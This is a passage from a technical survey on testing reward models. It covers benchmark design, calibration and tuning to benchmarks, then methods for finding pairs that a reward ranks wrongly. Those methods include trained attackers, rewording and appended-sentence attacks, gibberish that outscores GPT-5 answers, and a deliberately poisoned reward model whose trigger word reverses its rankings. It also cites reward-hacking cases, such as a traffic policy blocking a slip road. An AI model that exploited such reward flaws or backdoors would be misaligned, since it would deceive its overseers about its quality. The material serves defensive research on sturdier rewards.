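| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3% |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the correct result | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as a written policy requires | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question that the user asked | 98.4% |
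| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | 81.2% |

For the Factuality domain, the developers told some models to include subtle errors in their answers and also collected errors that models made unprompted. Reward models detected the deliberate errors more easily. Using only unprompted errors would have made the test harder, but there were too few of them, so the benchmark contains both kinds.

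For prompts with precise instructions, all four answers come from the same language model. Otherwise a reward model might have to compare a good answer that breaks the constraint with a poor one that follows it, and it isn't clear which should rank higher. Reward models also slightly favour answers from the language model they were built from, so the developers drew answers from 20 models across the benchmark.

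The Safety labels are more open to dispute. In one pair, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the preferred answer is a refusal, but some people would prefer instructions with good hygiene advice. The developers left out several contested categories and checked every item, but a reward model that prefers the other answer in a Safety pair can still be following a different policy.

Ties covers questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which have several correct answers and many wrong ones. The score combines two conditions: every correct answer must outscore every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers must exceed the spread among the correct ones. Suppose red gets 3.0, green 2.6, blue 2.2 and brown 1.0. Both conditions hold, because the lowest correct answer is 1.2 points above the wrong one and the correct answers differ by at most 0.8. If the scores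 are instead 5.0, 3.5, 2.0 and 1.5, every correct answer still outscores brown, but the second condition fails because the gap is 0.5 and the spread is 3.0. A language model trained on these scores would gain more from switching from blue to red than from switching from brown to blue.

### One rival or three

Suppose a reward model orders 90% of pairs correctly. To win an item with three rejected answers, it has to win three comparisons. If these are independent, the chance is

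$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729,$$

or about 73%. The score drops by 17 points although the reward model is the same.

The comparisons aren't independent, because all three involve the same preferred answer. A reward model that scores this answer too low will probably rank several rivals above it. The result can be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how much the errors overlap. The same effect appears with random scores, which put the preferred answer first 25% of the time, while three independent coin tosses would all succeed 12.5% of the time.

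Real results can fall between these extremes. In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on replies in counselling sessions. The model that did best on pairs ordered 86.5% of them correctly, but it scored the preferred reply above all four rivals in only 67.0% of the larger items. If its errors on the four comparisons were independent, the expected figure would be 56%. The ranking of models also changed on the larger items. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a general language model acting as a judge, ordered only 78.0% of pairs correctly but got 73.4% of the larger items right, more than any other model.

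Two scores on the same benchmark may measure different things. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each RewardBench 2 item into three pairs, which raises the chance level from 25% to 50%. The generative reward model RRM-32B scores 70.1 on RewardBench 2 in *Skill-RM* (2026) but 60.2 in *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which leaves out the Ties subset and sets aside 100 items per domain for another purpose.

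### Testing models that write verdicts

A scalar reward model reads one answer at a time and returns a number. A generative reward model can either rate each answer separately or look at all of them and choose the best. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on long answers. GPT-4o scored 60.9% when it chose among the answers and 41.1% when it rated them separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73.6% when choosing and 40.8% when rating.

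Ratings do worse largely because judges often give several answers the same mark. If a judge gives the right answer and one wrong answer 8 out of 10 and the others less, RewardBench 2 awards half a point, while Huang and colleagues count the whole item as wrong. RewardBench 2 also tries both methods on each generative model and reports the better result, which raises these models' scores slightly. The exception is the Ties subset, where one prompt can have more than 20 answers, so the code makes generative models rate each answer separately, according to the benchmark's instructions on Ecosyste.ms.

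How a benchmark counts tied scores can change how models rank. On *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of generated video, the model VisionReward gave tied scores on 21% of pairs. It ranks seventh if those pairs count as wrong and second if they are excluded.

A judge that is given two answers together may also favour whichever comes first. If a benchmark always listed the preferred answer first, a judge that always chose the first answer would score 100%. Frick and colleagues randomise the positions, which lowers that judge's score to 50%. But a biased judge still gets credit when the right answer happens to come first. A judge that picks the right answer in 60% of pairs whatever the order, and the first answer in the rest, scores 60% plus half of the remaining 40%, or 80%. A stricter test presents every pair in both orders and requires the right choice each time, which gives this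 judge 60%. Scalar models don't need such a test, because they score each answer separately.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affects accuracy. On PPE's correctness pairs, Claude 3.5 was right 68% of the time with one standard prompt and 59% with another. Asking for step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably help. In the counselling test by Zhou and colleagues, it lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy on items with four rivals from 62.7% to 57.8%, while giving the judge relevant reference material raised it to 65.8%. Reasoning does seem to help with maths. In the test by Huang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 90.2% of the reasoning pairs right, while most scalar models stayed around 70%, probably because they can't work through a solution before scoring it.

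Some low scores have little to do with judgement. Skywork-Critic, a small model fine-tuned to compare pairs, scored 25% when Huang and colleagues asked it to choose among four answers. In 69% of cases, its reply contained no usable verdict.

### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its Bradley–Terry predictions match how often raters choose each answer. For example, raters should choose the higher-scoring answer in about 73% of the pairs whose scores differ by 1. Accuracy doesn't measure calibration, because multiplying all the scores by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but raises the prediction for those pairs to 99.995%.

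PPE includes the Brier score, which penalises this kind of overconfidence. It is the squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened, averaged over all predictions. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 60% forecast scores 0.16 or 0.36. Frick and colleagues apply it to predictions about which language model is better, rather than to single answers.

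A reward model can also estimate how uncertain its verdicts are. The diffusion reward model of Wang and colleagues draws 32 scores for each answer instead of one, and the more two answers' scores overlap, the less certain the verdict. On RMB's helpfulness pairs, its accuracy was 80.8%. When the researchers dropped the 30% of pairs with the least certain verdicts, accuracy on the rest rose to 88.1%, which implies that it was only about 64% on the dropped pairs. A developer could send such pairs to a human rater. The result doesn't show that the model is calibrated in the strict sense, because a model can rank pairs correctly by difficulty and still overstate every probability.

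### Scores in 2026 and tuning to the test

*Skill-RM*, from June 2026, compares existing systems on three benchmarks:

| System | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Auto-Rubric-Qwen3-32B | Generative, with written criteria | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |
| RationaleRM-Qwen3-30B-A3B | Generative | not given | 87.1 | 82.0 |
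| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |

Yue and colleagues, also in June 2026, reported even higher scores. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general language model, a written guide to judging each domain, and it averaged 86.8% on the five RewardBench 2 domains other than Ties. The Skywork model's published scores average 84.7% on the same domains. Both comparisons predate the frontier models of late 2026, which may well do better.

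Precise instruction following is the weakest domain for both leaders, at 66.3% for the Skywork model and 76.1% for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek figure comes from only 60 prompts, so its margin of error is about plus or minus 11 points. This weakness is one of the easiest to work around, because a few lines of code can check whether an answer contains the letter u more reliably than any reward model can.

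Without the guide, DeepSeek scored 68.3%. A language model wrote the guide after studying 100 items per domain with their correct labels, and Yue and colleagues tested the guide on the remaining items. The gain is therefore real on this benchmark, but part of it probably comes from learning the benchmark's conventions. Accuracy on Safety, where the labels follow a particular policy on refusals, rose from 68.0% to 96.4%. In another experiment, a guide written for Focus reduced a smaller judge's accuracy on Factuality by about a fifth.

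A team can also tune to a benchmark unintentionally. If it trains 50 reward models and releases the one with the best RewardBench score, it has selected partly for luck on the benchmark's items, even if none of them appeared in training.

Outside teams may have tuned their reward models to the first RewardBench. The reward model LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 95.0% on it, and a smaller one that the RewardBench 2 developers trained from Llama 3.1 8B scores 88.8%. On RewardBench 2, they score almost the same, at 72.5% and 72.8%. Across a larger set of models, scores on the two benchmarks correlated less strongly for outside models than for the developers' own. *RewardBench 2* treats this as a possible sign of tuning to the first version. The weaker correlation could also arise because many outside models scored between 90% and 95% on the first version, and scores in such a narrow range would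 correlate weakly with any other scores.

New prompts solve the problem only until developers tune to those too. Frick and colleagues can collect human votes again at any time, with current models and new questions, but scores on each new set cannot be compared with older scores.

### Long answers, counselling and images

General benchmarks mostly use short answers to single questions. The answers in Huang and colleagues' benchmark average about 3,000 tokens (pieces of words) and cover question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. Language models supplied the labels in every category except mathematical reasoning. GPT-4o scored the answers against criteria it had written, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed that the preferred answer was better than the other three. A high score in these categories therefore means agreement with those two models.

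The preferred answers are also longer on average in all five categories, by 44% in question answering. Huang and colleagues argue that detail is a virtue in long answers. They may be right, but without a grid like RM-Bench's, nobody can tell whether a reward model gave an answer a higher score for its useful detail or just for its length.

They also tested where in a long answer an error is easiest to miss. They inserted false or harmful statements at different points in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and put a harmless counterpart at the same point in the other answer of the pair. GPT-4o missed more errors as the answers grew longer and did worst on errors in the middle. A scalar model from Skywork handled long answers better, but was best at catching errors near the end.

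For their counselling benchmark, Zhou and colleagues used 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy, each with six sessions. The preferred reply is the one the counsellor gave in the original case. Language models wrote the rejected replies and were instructed to include a subtle fault from a list of 21 that therapy clients have reported, such as not listening or judging the client. Three licensed practitioners examined 200 pairs and chose the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them, so the labels are unusually reliable. However, because the preferred and rejected replies come from different sources, a reward model might partly tell them apart by style. Zhou and colleagues removed replies of extreme length, which addresses only one such clue.

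The Skywork model that leads the June comparison on RewardBench 2 came 14th out of 16 in counselling. It ordered 73.1% of pairs correctly and won 45.6% of the larger items. A developer who used general scores to pick a reward model for a counselling system could have chosen one of the worst candidates.

Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, have extended the approach to answers that mix text and images.

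### What a domain average hides

A single average can hide large differences between domains. For RewardBench 2, researchers trained reward models from the same starting model on two collections of preferences. The one trained on Ai2's Tulu data averaged 63.5%, and the one trained on Skywork's data averaged 66.7%. The Tulu-trained model scored 11 points higher on Factuality (74.3% against 62.9%), while the Skywork-trained model scored 22 points higher on Focus (93.7% against 71.3%). For a developer worried about false statements, the Tulu-trained model is the better choice despite its lower average. Lambert, who worked on both versions of RewardBench, warns in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* against relying on "a narrow one-size-fits-all score".

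The average also depends on how the benchmark weights its items. RewardBench 2 gives every domain equal weight, so each of the 102 Ties prompts counts nearly five times as much as each of the 495 Focus prompts. Small domains make the total noisier. On precise instructions, the Skywork model leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 66.3% to 61.9%, a difference of seven prompts out of 160. The total in the benchmark of Huang and colleagues combines reasoning items, which have two answers and a chance level of 50%, with items that have four answers and a chance level of 25%.

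Averages within a domain can mislead in the same way. Refusing is correct for 284 of RM-Bench's 441 safety prompts. The other 157 sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. A reward model that always preferred the refusal would get every harmless prompt wrong and still score 64% on the safety prompts.

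## Searching for pairs that the reward gets wrong

A fixed set of pairs can reveal only the mistakes that someone thought to test for, so researchers have developed ways to search for pairs that a reward ranks wrongly. Some methods start from bad behaviour that has already appeared in training. Others use a program to look for outcomes that score too highly, or reword a correctly ranked pair until the reward reverses its ranking.

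### Editing bad behaviour out of a trajectory

When a policy does something undesirable in training, the designer needs to know whether the reward encourages it. Knox and colleagues suggest changing the trajectory just enough to remove the behaviour, then comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably contains a loophole, and the designer has found a pair that the reward ranks wrongly.

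Suppose a reward gives a car 5 points each time it overtakes and subtracts 1 point per second. In training, the car overtakes a lorry, slows down to let the lorry pass, and overtakes it again, which adds 3 seconds to the trip. In the edited trajectory, the car overtakes once and drives on. The second overtake adds 5 points and the extra seconds subtract 3, so the original trajectory scores 2 points more than the edited one. If the penalty were 2 points per second, the original would score 1 point less. The policy would then be acting against its reward, and the designer should look for the fault in the training.

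A larger edit would make the result harder to interpret. If the edited car also took a shorter route, the time it saved could hide the gain from overtaking twice. The edited trajectory also has to be one that could really happen.

The main limit is that somebody has to notice the behaviour first. If the policy is too weak to find a loophole, the designer has nothing to edit, and a subtle loophole may lower performance without standing out. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers they reviewed. They suspect that the designers had already removed such loopholes by trial and error, which would leave mainly subtle ones.

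### Letting a trained policy propose the pairs

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose a search that doesn't depend on anyone spotting the problem. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, starts with a hand-written reward and a reference policy, such as an older controller or a policy that imitates a few demonstrations. It then repeats four steps:

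1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy, and pair up their trajectories.
3. Ask people which trajectory in each pair they prefer.
4. Fit a correction to the reward so that it agrees with their answers.

Training a policy on the reward is a way to search for pairs that the reward gets wrong. If the reward has a loophole that training can find, the trained policy will tend to use it. The reference policy probably won't, so people get a clear choice between the two policies.

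There is more than one way to correct the reward when it ranks a pair wrongly. Suppose the trained policy's trajectory scores 100 and the reference policy's scores 60, but people prefer the reference policy's. The correction could take more than 40 points from the first or add more than 40 to the second. The method favours taking points away, because hand-written rewards usually go wrong by scoring some behaviour too highly. It also discourages changes to the reward on pairs that the original ranked correctly. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed both of these features, the corrected reward began to favour the reference policy's mistakes, and training became less stable.

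They tested the method on four simulated tasks with rewards known to go wrong. In one, the reward is the average speed of traffic, and a policy trained on it makes self-driving cars block a slip road so that vehicles already on the highway keep moving fast. In another, the reward leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and the policy keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low. The other two tasks involve insulin doses, where the reward puts cost ahead of health, and a grid where visiting a sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered.

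After two corrections, the method produced better policies than every alternative in three tasks and matched the best alternative in the traffic task. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and asking about the pairs on which the learned reward was most uncertain. By the end, the method matched or beat all of them in every task, and its policies outperformed the reference policies. These results also held when the reference policy acted at random.

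However, a simulation, not people, generated each preference from the true reward, with some random noise. A human rater in the insulin task would have to compare two records of 5,760 steps each, and might do much worse.

The repaired rewards also worked when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used them to train new policies. Training for longer gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance eventually fell in the insulin task, so the repaired reward probably still had a flaw there. The theory guarantees only that, with unlimited data and raters who judge the quality of decisions without error, the method eventually yields a policy at least as good as the reference policy, which may itself be poor.

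### Guiding language models towards the mistakes

The same idea works for text. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, build answers token by token using the reward model they want to test. To find good answers that it underrates, they start with a language model trained to write answers that people prefer. At each step they take its five most likely next tokens and choose the one that lowers the reward most, with an extra term meant to keep the text fluent. To find bad answers that the reward model overrates, they start with a language model trained on reversed preferences and choose tokens that raise the reward.

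The search starts from a real pair in the training data and looks for a new good answer that scores below the pair's rejected answer, or a new bad answer that scores above the preferred one. In one case, a reward model gave −1.2 to a refusal to help with a cyberattack. The original answers, which both described ways to carry it out, scored 3.3 and 2.1. The refusal was full of misspellings and stray capitals, so some of its low score may reflect bad writing, but a reward model trained for safety should still rank it first.

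Pathmanathan and Huang used two safety preference datasets, with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether the new answers were still as harmful or harmless as intended. For preferred answers, the guided search found failures more reliably than random edits or prompts based on a list of likely biases. For rejected answers, those simpler methods also found failures, and the guided search missed some. With ten or more candidate tokens at each step, the guided search found more of these failures but produced less readable text.

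They then made new training pairs from the failures, starting from 5% of the original pairs. Each starting pair can yield a good and a bad variant, so the training set grew by about 10%. The reward models, built on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, were on average less affected by padding, repetition, misspellings and capital letters, which the search had not been designed to produce, though results for capital letters alone were slightly worse.

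Accuracy on unchanged test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs in each, those drops are three and nine pairs. The way the failures were added to training had a much larger effect. When Pathmanathan and Huang further trained a finished reward model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely above chance. The good results came from training a new model on the old and new pairs together.

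Human raters could judge the pairs this method finds, but the study used language models instead. The labels are therefore somewhat uncertain, particularly when an answer is harmless but badly written.

### Training an attacker and retraining the target

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, go further and train a language model specifically to find failures. This attacker looks for answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores low. It earns

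$$R_1 - \lambda R_2,$$

where $R_1$ is the target's score, $R_2$ is the other model's score, and $\lambda$ is usually greater than 1. With $\lambda = 2$, an answer that scores 1 on the target and −3 on the other model earns 7, while an answer that scores 1 on both earns −1. If the target scores an answer no higher than the average ordinary answer to the same prompt, the attacker gets a much lower reward, so it can't succeed just by writing something both models dislike.

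The method treats disagreement between reward models as a sign that something is wrong. In a controlled experiment, disagreement was a reasonable signal for the attacker's strange answers, where its correlation with quality was −0.70, but useless for answers from an ordinary language model, where the correlation was −0.05.

That experiment used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and smaller ones as targets. Under its strict criterion, an attack succeeded only if the target scored the answer above average and the stand-in scored it nearly two standard deviations below average. The trained attacker succeeded on every test prompt, while a standard attack that replaces words with synonyms never succeeded. Ordinary over-optimisation, in which a policy was trained on the target for three times as long as was useful, succeeded only 1.3% of the time, so it exposed few of the failures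 that a dedicated attacker could find.

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading public reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. More than 80% of the attacks succeeded, as judged by human raters and two large language models. Some of the overrated answers had no punctuation, and some had random text in the middle.

For retraining, they added about 1,000 pairs that ranked an ordinary answer above an attack answer. They didn't ask anyone to label these pairs, because attack answers are nearly always worse. At a success rate of 80%, up to 200 of those labels could be wrong, although a filter that keeps only cases of strong disagreement should reduce that number. They then attacked the new reward model, added its failures to the data and trained another. The attack stopped working after two rounds.

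A different attacker might still have succeeded against the retrained reward models. Ordinary RLHF provides more convincing evidence, because the policy finds high-scoring outputs differently from the attacker. With the retrained models, training could run for three times as many steps before the policy began to exploit the reward. Retraining on the attacker's examples had therefore corrected at least some errors that those examples didn't include.

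### Rewording pairs that the reward ranked correctly

Testers can also search for errors without collecting new human rankings. They take an already labeled pair, change the wording or format without changing which answer is better, and check whether the reward still ranks the better answer higher.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 such changes to pairs from the first RewardBench. They include paraphrasing the text, translating it into Spanish and back, adding typos, putting quotation marks around it, and renaming the variables in a program. Most changes affect both answers equally, so a loss of style shouldn't alter the ranking. A few are deliberately misleading, such as code comments that label the correct program bad and the incorrect one good.

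All ten reward models in the study, seven scalar and three generative, lost accuracy, and some changes pushed models below 50%. One change exposed a flaw in the benchmark's maths pairs, where the correct answer always presented the final result in one format and the wrong answer always used another. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from above 95% to 73% in one case, so the original score had depended partly on formatting. RM-Bench's style contrasts guard against some shortcuts of this kind. The scalar model with the best original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

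The drop in accuracy can understate how many rankings change when pairs are reworded. Suppose a reward model ranks 95 of 100 pairs correctly. If rewording makes 10 of those wrong and corrects 3 of the other 5, accuracy falls by 7 points, but 13 rankings have reversed.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. The training loss for each answer is

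$$(r - s)^2 + \alpha (r - \tilde{r})^2,$$

where $s$ is the human score, $r$ is the model's score for the original answer, $\tilde{r}$ is its score for the paraphrase, and $\alpha$ sets how much consistency matters. If the human score is 4 and the model gives 4 to the original and 3 to the paraphrase, the first term is 0 and the second is $\alpha$. The model has rated the original perfectly but still has to bring the two scores together.

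| Benchmark category | Standard model, original pairs | Standard model, changed pairs | Paraphrase-trained, original pairs | Paraphrase-trained, changed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The training used only paraphrases, but it also helped with the other kinds of change. On the chat pairs, for example, those other changes lowered accuracy by 15.9 points for the standard model and 8.3 for the new one. On the safety pairs, the new model's accuracy falls less when the wording changes, but only because it starts lower, and it is less accurate than the standard model on the changed pairs too.

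The new model also chose better answers in best-of-N sampling and in training on the selected answers. According to a language-model judge, its choices won up to 59% of comparisons with the standard model's. Later work has used the same test, *reWordBench*, to compare training methods. For example, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reports results for reward models built on Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5.

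### Rewording until the order flips

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a more persistent search. The search finds the five places in each answer where a change would affect the scores most and has GPT-4o rephrase them without changing the meaning. It repeats this until the ranking reverses, up to 15 times. Another search adds a warning to the end of the better answer and an endorsement to the end of the worse one, trying up to five versions.

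The table shows how many initially correct rankings each search reversed. The first two columns of results use safety preferences, and the last two use pairs of true and false answers.

| Reward model | Safety, rephrasing | Safety, added sentences | Truth, rephrasing | Truth, added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 36.0% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | 37.8% | 33.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
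| Beaver 7B | 53.2% | 76.0% | 60.0% | 99.4% |
| Deliberately poisoned 7B model | 30.7% | 26.6% | 27.7% | 23.9% |

The last model was trained on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned to create a backdoor. Putting a trigger word in the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct safety rankings and 96.9% of its correct truth rankings. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have little chance of finding this with ordinary pairs. The model even looks more stable than the others under the two ordinary searches.

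The truth results deserve less weight. Before any changes, the first three models ranked only 14% to 28% of those pairs correctly, well below chance, so their reversal rates cover only a small and unusual subset. The added sentences also make for a questionable test, because a reader who believed a warning might reasonably think less of the answer. Rephrasing the safety pairs gives the clearest evidence of a fault in the reward.

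The study then uses sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A classifier based on these features could tell rephrased safety pairs from the originals with 92% to 95% accuracy, while one based on the raw internal activity got 51% to 56%, close to guessing. The rephrasing had therefore changed the models' internal activity in a consistent way that was hard to detect without the autoencoder.

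The researchers used the features to correct scores without retraining the reward model. On the larger Skywork model, a learned correction restored 81.3% of the safety rankings that added sentences had reversed, but only 20.5% of those that rephrasing had reversed. It did somewhat worse on changes it hadn't been trained on, restoring 68.7% when the added sentences used a different vocabulary and 17.8% when Claude did the rephrasing instead of GPT-4o.

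In the rephrasing experiment, correcting the scores also reversed 6.2% of the ordinary safety pairs that the model had ranked correctly. The correction fixed a fifth of the pairs that rephrasing had reversed, so on a test set containing only these two kinds of pairs, it raises accuracy only if more than about 23% are pairs that rephrasing reversed. It had little effect on other tasks, with accuracy on RewardBench 2 staying at about 87%.

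### Searching outside ordinary language

The searches so far mostly produce text that a person can read. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained language models to find high-scoring text that need not be readable. The attacking model writes a response, a fixed substitution of tokens turns it into nonsense, and the target reward model scores the nonsense. Reinforcement learning then trains the attacking model to raise that score. This requires only the reward model's scores, not access to its internal workings.

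Zhang and colleagues mainly attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had ranked first on RewardBench 2. They collected eight responses to each of 100 prompts and compared each response with an answer by GPT-5. They tested two ways of substituting tokens and repeated the attack on a similar reward model based on Qwen3 8B.

| Text | Llama model: average score | Llama model: share above GPT-5 | Qwen model: average score | Qwen model: share above GPT-5 |
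|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, mismatched vocabularies | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

Random tokens scored badly, so the reward models don't reward all nonsense. The shuffled text also started with an average score of −18 on the Llama model and outscored the GPT-5 answers only as training progressed. The successful responses mixed repeated fragments of code with words from several languages.

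Length mattered in at least one version of the attack. Truncated responses scored lower on average than the GPT-5 answers at every length up to 1,792 tokens. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, their average score jumped from about 7 to more than 30, so a tester who checked only short nonsense would have missed the failure.

Zhang and colleagues suggest adversarial training as a defence but didn't test whether retraining on the gibberish prevents new attacks. Bukharin and colleagues retrained their reward models on readable attacks, so their results don't show this either.

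### Whether it matters if no policy would write the text

A language model that starts out fluent in English is very unlikely to produce this gibberish by chance. RLHF usually makes this even less likely by subtracting a penalty from the reward, called the KL penalty, for moving away from the starting model. Zhang and colleagues switched this penalty off, and their token substitution made the search start among nonsense. They did not show that ordinary training would produce the same text.

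A rough calculation shows how strong the protection can be. Suppose the starting model gives each token of a 2,048-token gibberish answer a probability of 1 in 1,000. The penalty for a policy that always writes this answer is its weight, $\beta$, times

$$2{,}048 \times \ln(1{,}000) \approx 14{,}100.$$

With a weight of 0.01, that is about 141 points. The best gibberish outscores the GPT-5 answers by only 26 points on average, so switching to it would be a net gain only if the weight were below about 0.002. Best-of-N sampling is safe because the starting model would almost never produce such an answer. Both cases fit the proof that errors on improbable outputs matter little.

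The protection disappears if developers train without the penalty, or with a very small one. It also doesn't apply when other people supply the text. Developers also use reward models to select training data and moderate content, and someone who wants a text to pass can write it to score highly. A separate check on how probable the text is can easily catch gibberish. Missing punctuation, a few misspellings or slightly different wording are much harder to filter out, and a policy can produce them with small changes to its normal writing, so a developer with limited time should fix the reward model's errors on such text first.

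### Failure rates from a search and in ordinary use

A reversal rate of 41% doesn't mean that the reward model gets 41% of ordinary paraphrases wrong. The search in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* could make up to 15 attempts per pair and needed only one to work. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of reversing the ranking, the chance of at least one reversal would be

$$1 - 0.97^{15} \approx 37\%.$$

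The actual search also chose the words most likely to change the score, so the failure rate for a randomly chosen paraphrase could be lower still. Wu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their paraphrases, which didn't target any particular reward model, lowered the standard model's accuracy by 5 to 12 points. The models and measures differ, so the two sets of results are only loosely comparable.

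Rates from different searches are hard to compare for similar reasons. In their controlled experiment, Bukharin and colleagues made four attacks per prompt and kept the one on which the reward models disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues counted every response separately, but only after training the attacker on 10,000 prompts. A search with more attempts will usually find more failures in the same reward model, so a rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

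To estimate how often a reward fails in ordinary use, a tester can ask raters to rank a random sample of answers from the language model that people will use. This gives a fair estimate for the current model, but the failure rate can rise as training on the reward changes the model.

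## What a passed set of pairs rules out

A reward that ranks every test pair correctly may still misrank untested pairs. For a hand-written reward with a few weights, a tester can work out exactly which weight values the pairs rule out. For a neural reward model, the tester can usually get only a statistical limit on how often it misranks pairs, and training against the model can make rare mistakes more common.

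### Each pair cuts the possible weights in half

Many hand-written rewards are weighted sums. The designer picks features, such as kilometres driven and crashes, and gives each one a weight. Let $\Phi(\tau)$ be the list of feature totals along a trajectory and $w$ the list of weights. The return is $w \cdot \Phi(\tau)$, which is each total times its weight, added up. If people prefer A to B, the reward passes when

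$$w \cdot \bigl(\Phi(A) - \Phi(B)\bigr) > 0.$$

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) build tests from inequalities of this kind. Reversing the signs of all the weights that satisfy an inequality gives weights that violate it, so each pair rules out half of all possible weights. Several pairs together leave only the weights that satisfy every inequality.

In the earlier toy reward for a 10 km trip (1 point per kilometre, minus $c$ for a crash halfway, 0 for parking), three preferences limit $c$ as follows:

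| People prefer | To | So $c$ must be |
|---|---|---|
| Staying parked | A certain crash | above 5 |
| Staying parked | A trip with a 1% risk of crashing | above 995 |
| A trip with a one-in-a-million risk | Staying parked | below about 10 million |

With a 1% risk of a crash, the expected return of driving is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (5 − $c$) = 9.95 − 0.01$c$, which is negative only if $c$ is above 995. The pair with the certain crash then adds no new limit, because any $c$ above 995 is also above 5, so a tester who reports three passes has learned only two limits.

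The remaining range of $c$ is wide. If a car crashes once every 100,000 km, driving scores higher than parking when $c$ is 1,000 and lower when $c$ is 1 million. The earlier rough estimates for a drunk and a sober teenage driver, about 2,000 and 74,000, both fall inside the range. But a wide range does no harm if all the remaining weights lead to the same decision in every choice the car faces. If the only trip available carries a 10% risk of crashing, parking scores higher for every $c$ in the range.

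If the designer hadn't fixed the weight on distance, the one-in-a-million pair would also be needed to rule out a reward that subtracts 1 point per kilometre and ignores crashes. That reward always favours parking, so it would pass the other two pairs.

### Weights that the pairs never test

If we add a term to the toy reward that gives $b$ points for each red light the car runs, $b$ has no effect on any comparison, because none of the outcomes in the table involves a red light. The reward passes with either a 100-point penalty or a 100-point bonus, although the bonus would train a car to look for red lights to run. $b$ would also have no effect if the car ran exactly one red light in both outcomes of every pair. A feature that is equal within every pair cancels out, so the test does not constrain its weight.

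The tester can fix this by adding one more pair, in which the two trips are identical except that the car runs a red light on one of them. Passing this pair requires $b$ to be below 0.

Features that always change together cause a less obvious version of the problem. If every test drive takes one minute per kilometre, a reward of 1 point per kilometre gives the same returns as a reward of 2 points per kilometre minus 1 point per minute, so no pair of these drives can distinguish the two. In slow traffic, at two minutes per kilometre, the first reward still gives 1 point per kilometre and the second gives 0.

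A tester can check for both problems before anyone ranks the pairs. Each pair gives one row in a table of feature differences. If the table has fewer independent rows than there are weights, at least one combination of weights is untested.

Sometimes no weights satisfy every pair. Abel, Dabney and colleagues show in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that a linear program, a standard method for solving sets of linear inequalities, can either find a reward that fits a ranking of trajectories or establish that none exists. One of their impossible tasks has the same structure as a robot putting out two plates, each red or blue, for an owner who wants them to match. If the reward for each plate depends only on its place and colour, the returns for red-red and blue-blue add up to the same total as the returns for red-blue and blue-red, so the matching tables can't both outscore the mismatched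 ones. When no weights fit, further tuning can't help, and the designer needs to look for a missing feature or a wrong label.

Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. So passing in one environment is no evidence that the same weights can pass in another.

### A short test that can certify a reward

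Brown and colleagues wanted a short test that guarantees the alignment of any robot that passes. They count a robot as exactly aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward. The robot's own reward weights can differ from the human's, so the test only has to exclude weights that could lead to a worse policy, rather than shrink the region to a single point.

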